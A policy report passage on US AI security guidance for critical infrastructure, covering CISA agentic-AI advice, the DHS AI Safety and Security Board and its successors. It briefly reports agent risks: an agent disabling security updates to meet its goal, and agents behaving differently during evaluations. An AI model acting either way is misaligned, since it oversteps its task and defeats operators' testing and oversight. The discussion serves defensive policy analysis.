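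CISA has since published more specific advice. The most useful for plant operators is joint guidance on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It was out by mid-January 2026, when *CISA Issues New AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* (Robb, 2026) reported on it. BP, Cisco and several security companies contributed, but S&T is not among the agencies listed.

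The agencies set out four principles: understand AI, consider whether it suits the plant, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The second is welcome, because an operator should ask whether an established technology would do the job before buying an AI system.

They are also much more definite than DHS was in 2024 about what AI should and should not do. Predictive models may work close to the machinery, for example to spot early signs of a fault. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically belong in the business offices and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A human should normally stay involved wherever AI controls equipment, and the plant should be able to return to manual control or conventional automation if the AI fails.

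The agencies prefer a network layout in which a plant sends data out to an AI system without giving the system a permanent connection back in. At the imaginary water utility, the dosing software would receive copies of the sensor readings but have no route to the pump. Someone who broke into the vendor's computers could then corrupt the dosing recommendation but could not use the connection to reach the controls.

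The guidance also specifies much of what DHS left unspecified about vendors. Operators should negotiate contracts that require a vendor to disclose the AI features in its products, the origin of the models and where they run. The vendor should tell customers if it finds that its AI can give improper advice. Operators should be able to switch off AI features, and should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. They should also decide whether the vendor may train its models on their data.

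The guidelines include a fictional case in which an operator considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The case sets clear targets, such as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but is weaker on risk. The only danger it mentions is that the operator may replace equipment too early, though a missed failure could be far more serious. The guidelines define risk as probability combined with consequences, but their own example estimates neither for the generator, so the gap that GAO found remains.

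In the guidelines, the agencies acknowledge some unsolved problems. International technical standards for AI mostly cover office computing, and it is an open question, the agencies say, whether current tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial plants. Both problems would be natural subjects for the Science and Technology Directorate, which had listed explainable AI among its objectives in 2021.

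### AI agents, for operators and attackers

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents, which are systems that can plan a task and carry it out with little supervision. They usually combine a language model with other software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote the full document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with CISA, the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

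The central advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems. But the agencies also write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and support "mission-critical capabilities", so some operators have presumably gone further than the advice allows.

The agencies divide the dangers into five types:

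- *Privilege*: an agent has more access than its task requires, so anyone who hijacks it gains that access too.
- *Design and configuration*: a poor setup lets an attacker move from one agent to another, or use a permission that should have expired.
- *Behaviour*: an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. Told to keep a system running, it might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- *Structure*: an error in one agent spreads to others that trust its output.
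- *Accountability*: so many agents contribute to a decision that nobody can establish which one caused a mistake.

Most of these would count as attacks on AI systems or design failures under the 2024 guidelines. The newer document adds practical controls. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity and the minimum access for its task. A human should approve any action that would have serious consequences or be hard to reverse. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Operators should give agents little autonomy at first and extend it only as testing justifies.

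The agencies warn that AI agents are difficult to test because they may behave differently during evaluations, and small changes in wording can alter the results. They consider current methods so limited that reliable validation is "nearly impossible", and ask researchers for better evaluations, realistic test data and more information about threats. This is the clearest request for research in any of CISA's advice to operators described here. The agencies addressed it to security researchers in general and gave S&T no particular task.

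Attackers also use AI agents, and on 30 November 2026 CISA issued an alert about tools that use language models to automate parts of a break-in. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA reports that it has responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. The tools exploit the same weaknesses as before but let attackers work faster and against more targets. CISA therefore recommends familiar defences: taking equipment off the public internet where possible, installing updates promptly, using logins that resist phishing and limiting each account's access.

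CISA now has real cases in the first of the three risk categories, whereas the lead agencies largely lacked them in January 2024. CISA did not publish a count or a breakdown by sector, so a water utility still cannot tell from the alert how likely it is to be affected.

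## The AI Safety and Security Board and its November 2024 framework

DHS announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 29 April 2024, the same day it published the guidelines. Executive Order 14110 had called for the Board. The Board's main product was a framework that DHS published that November. Like the guidelines, the framework covered infrastructure operators, but it also covered the companies that build AI models and those that run data centres.

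### How DHS set up the Board

The Board could have up to 35 members besides the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024). The Secretary chaired it but could not vote, picked the vice chair, and could appoint or dismiss members at will. Members served for two years and could serve up to two more terms. Their role was "solely advisory", so the Board could not bind companies or DHS.

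DHS ran the Board through its Office of Partnership and Engagement, which manages relations with outside groups. The notice does not mention S&T or CISA. Staff from either could have briefed the members, but DHS gave neither agency a seat or a formal task.

The Secretary also exempted the Board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires advisory committees to announce their meetings, open them to the public and release their papers. DHS cited the sensitivity of the subject. That is reasonable up to a point, since no power company would describe its weak spots in an open meeting. But the exemption meant outsiders could not see which member had argued for what.

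Members sat as representatives, not as special government employees. In federal practice, a representative speaks for an organisation or an interest and is not subject to the conflict-of-interest rules for government employees. A chief executive could therefore properly argue for the company's interests.

### Who was on it

Alejandro Mayorkas, then DHS Secretary, started the board with 22 members, who are listed in Industrial Cyber's *US DHS establishes AI Safety and Security Board*. Ten ran technology companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet (Google's parent) and Satya Nadella of Microsoft led companies that were developing the most advanced models or selling access to them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD led companies that design AI chips, and Chuck Robbins led Cisco, which makes network equipment. The other three were Adam Selipsky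 of Amazon Web Services, Arvind Krishna of IBM and Shantanu Narayen of Adobe.

Three more executives came from Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the defence company Northrop Grumman. The public officials were the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and President Biden's science adviser. Three members led civil rights or civil liberties organisations. The last three were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

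Nearly half the members came from the industry whose duties they would help to define, so they had reason to prefer duties they already met or duties that fell on their customers. Mayorkas saw their involvement as a strength. When the framework came out, he said industry had been "very, very helpful in ensuring that the guidelines are practical", according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. A cloud company does know better than a civil servant what it can monitor, but guidelines that are practical for the company can still leave a customer such as a hospital with most of the risk.

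The shortage of operators is therefore a bigger problem than the number of technology executives. No bank, hospital, telephone company or privately owned utility had a seat on the board. The member closest to representing a utility was probably the mayor of Seattle, a city that owns its water and electricity suppliers. Meta, then a leading developer of open models, was also missing. Duties are harder to divide when an operator downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, perhaps without a contract with anyone.

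DHS planned a first meeting in early May 2024 and quarterly meetings after that. The Board was to recommend ways to adopt AI safely in essential services. It was also to be a forum where AI companies, operators and the department could share information about security risks, according to Help Net Security's *DHS establishes AI Safety and Security Board to protect critical infrastructure*.

### Five groups and their duties

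DHS published the Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure on 14 November 2024, nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The voluntary framework covers all 16 sectors. DHS kept the three risk categories from the guidelines and assigned duties to five groups. It sorted the duties into five areas, which the law firm Morrison Foerster lists as securing environments, responsible model and system design, data governance, safe and secure deployment, and monitoring performance and impact.

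The main duties below come from the law firms Morrison Foerster, Alston & Bird, and Kirkland (2024), in *DHS Issues AI Framework to Secure Critical Infrastructure*.

| Group | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Cloud and compute providers | Vet suppliers of hardware and software; control access to systems; look for vulnerabilities; plan backups with customers; give customers a way to report suspicious activity |
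| AI developers | Build in security from the start; test models for bias, weaknesses and ways they could fail; check for dangerous capabilities, for example in cyberattacks; support independent assessment of riskier models; help operators make their own risk assessments |
| Infrastructure operators | Maintain strong cybersecurity; keep people involved in decisions that could do serious damage; bring senior executives into key decisions; tell the public how they use AI; monitor its performance and share what they learn with developers |
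| Civil society, including universities and unions | Help to write standards; research ways to evaluate AI for infrastructure; inform the public and policymakers |
| Public sector | Advance standards through law and regulation; fund research; cooperate across levels of government and with other countries; use AI responsibly in public services |

The framework goes further than the April guidelines, in which DHS told operators to agree with their vendors on who would reduce which risks. It proposes a division of duties that a small utility could use when negotiating with vendors. Some duties are easy to check. For example, a customer can ask a cloud company how it vets suppliers. Others are very vague, such as the developers' duty to ensure that models "reflect human values and goals", which would be hard to write into a contract for software that schedules trains.

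The public sector's duty to fund research is the part of the framework that most clearly fits S&T. But DHS assigned that duty to government in general, and the accounts by Kirkland, Federal News Network and the two law firms do not mention S&T. The framework gave civil society the most relevant research task, working out how to evaluate AI for infrastructure. S&T could have funded universities to do it, as research agencies often do.

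### A faulty update at an electricity company

A hypothetical electricity company uses AI to estimate how much power its lines can carry. A line heats up as it carries more current, and wind cools it, so the safe limit changes with the weather. The company rents the software from an AI developer, which runs it on a cloud provider's computers.

One night the developer installs a faulty update that makes the model process wind speeds in miles per hour as if they were in metres per second, so it uses wind speeds more than twice the true values. The next afternoon it sends the control room a power limit for a busy line that is far above the safe level. The line overheats, sags into a tree and shuts down.

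*The developer* had the first chance to prevent this. DHS recommended testing AI under a wide range of conditions, including normal ones. A test on a still day would have missed the error, because zero is the same in both units, but a comparison with old records from windy days should have exposed it. The developer should also have told the company what was changing, so that the company could assess the risk.

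*The cloud provider's* job was to have a backup plan, which here might mean keeping the previous version of the model available so that the company could return to it within minutes. The provider did not cause the fault and could hardly have spotted it, since its computers were working normally.

*The electricity company* had the last chance to catch the error. It could have run the new version beside the old one for a week before relying on it. It should have required an engineer to approve any large rise in a line's limit, and a temperature sensor on the line would have shown that the model was wrong. Afterwards, the company should send its data to the developer, whose other customers may have the same update.

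*Civil society and government* act much earlier or later. University researchers could have developed a standard test for this kind of software, perhaps with public money. Regulators could have made clear whether a company must report a failure that no attacker caused.

The framework shows that "the vendor tested it" and "the customer approved it" are both poor excuses. The contract and existing law, not the framework, would decide who pays for the damage. The company and the developer could also each rely on the other's tests unless the contract specifies who must approve an update before it goes live.

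### Would companies follow it?

The developer in this example could ignore the framework without breaking any rule. The US grid has mandatory reliability standards, but they apply to the companies that own, operate or use the grid, not to their software suppliers. Morrison Foerster compares the framework with the European Union's AI Act, which classifies AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure. The Act sets legal requirements for such systems, including risk assessment, traceable results and human oversight.

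Mayorkas told reporters that all 23 Board members (the Board had gained one by November) supported the framework. He expected them to implement it themselves and persuade other organisations to do the same, until it became the common standard.

This is most plausible for cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market, and all three had seats on the board, Google through its parent company. If they put the duties into their standard contracts, thousands of small operators would benefit without having to negotiate. It is much less plausible for the operators, because the chief executives of an airline and an oil company have little influence over a rural water utility. Companies are also most likely to put off the duties that cost most, such as independent assessment of a model, when nobody can require them. In Federal News Network's account, Mayorkas did not set a date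 for members to comply or explain how anyone would check.

Early reactions were friendly. Krishna called the framework a "powerful tool" for guiding responsible use of AI, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce, who was not among the first 22 members, called it "a vital step", according to Kirkland. She also wrote that government contractors were paying attention. Morrison Foerster thought the recommendations might become an industry standard with or without the new administration's help. But neither Krishna nor Benioff described anything that his company would do differently. Better evidence that the framework had changed practice would be a cloud contract that included its duties, or a developer that had opened a model to outside assessors because of them.

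### How the Board ended

Mayorkas said in November that he hoped the Board would continue under President Trump and that the framework "will endure" in any case. On 20 January 2025, Trump's first day in office, acting secretary Benjamine Huffman cancelled all memberships of DHS advisory committees. In a memo, Huffman cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told the outlet that replacing members was fairly standard when administrations change.

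Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, objected to the dismissals in a 29 January letter to Kristi Noem, the new Secretary. He accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss everyone before replacements were ready. He asked Noem to reinstate the members or quickly appoint qualified successors. Peters was most worried about the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had been investigating Chinese hacking of US telephone companies. He mentioned the AI board only in an attached list of committees.

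Noem abolished the Board with effect from 7 March. She ended eight bodies at once, according to DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). They included the Homeland Security Science and Technology Advisory Committee, which was S&T's panel of outside advisers, and the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), through which CISA met industry. The notice cites a presidential order of 19 February on shrinking the federal bureaucracy and states that ending the committees was in the department's best interest, but gives no separate reason for any of the eight.

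Noem could have kept the Board because the Homeland Security Act still gave the Secretary the power to set up advisory committees. Mayorkas had founded the Board partly under that power and partly under Biden's order, which Trump had revoked. Ending the Board did not withdraw the framework, but it did remove the group that Mayorkas had relied on to promote it.

The loss of CIPAC mattered more to most operators. Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership* explains that CIPAC had brought government and industry together since 2006 to share information on security risks. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that operators felt blindsided and that many lost access to threat intelligence and support they had come to depend on. S&T lost its panel in the same week, so DHS had cut off outside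 advice on its research and closed its main forum for hearing what operators needed.

### What has replaced these channels

In July 2026, about 16 months after Noem's decision, DHS set up a direct successor to CIPAC, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CISA manages it and appoints its members. It has councils for the official sectors, for threats that cross sectors, for industries and for regions. Like the AI board, it is exempt from the open-meetings law. A source told CyberScoop that Markwayne Mullin, who had replaced Noem as Secretary, wanted to repair relations with operators who felt abandoned.

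ANCHOR-CI should be more flexible than CIPAC. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA said it would allow working groups on single topics, such as the security of industrial control equipment, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AI could easily be one of those topics. But DHS left out the liability protections that companies had valued in CIPAC, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. A hospital's lawyers may therefore advise it to say little about an AI failure in front of regulators and competitors. Bob Kolasky, former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, said it was still unclear whether ANCHOR-CI would improve on CIPAC, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

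No single body has replaced the AI board, though several efforts cover parts of its work. The AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which the White House proposed in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, would come closest to the board's role as a forum. Many sectors already have such a centre, where companies warn one another about threats, but this would be the first devoted to a technology. DHS would set it up with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House cyber office. In February 2026 Andersen called the plan a "pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre does not appear to have opened since.

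The administration moved faster on software flaws, after AI companies released models that could find them in large numbers. In a June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, opened in July. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, DHS and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House (2026) described DHS as taking part through CISA and did not mention S&T.

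Like the Board, Gold Eagle brings together AI developers and providers of essential services, but its purpose is much narrower. It probably would not have helped with the faulty update at the electricity company, because a mistake over units is not a security hole. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

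On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that it is to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups. Mayorkas had put much the same groups on the Board. The task force belongs to the government, whereas the Board's members were mostly outsiders who could give the Secretary unsolicited advice.

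CISA had no visible part in the task force. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts warned the group could have trouble working with operators without the agency. Its absence seems a serious weakness, since CISA runs ANCHOR-CI and leads half the sectors.

The task force has taken up at least one problem that GAO's audit exposed, the lack of data on how often attacks happen. On 12 November it discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. At the time, the 2015 law protecting companies that share cyber threat information was close to expiring.

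Making AI its own critical infrastructure sector would be a more lasting arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, proposed this in 2026, with CISA as the sector's lead agency. AI developers and data centres would then have a permanent federal partner and access to free security services and threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told CyberScoop that he expected agencies to fight over who would lead, partly because the Commerce and Treasury departments had become more prominent in AI policy under Trump. He noted that ANCHOR-CI already lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, which might bring in the largest AI developers sooner.
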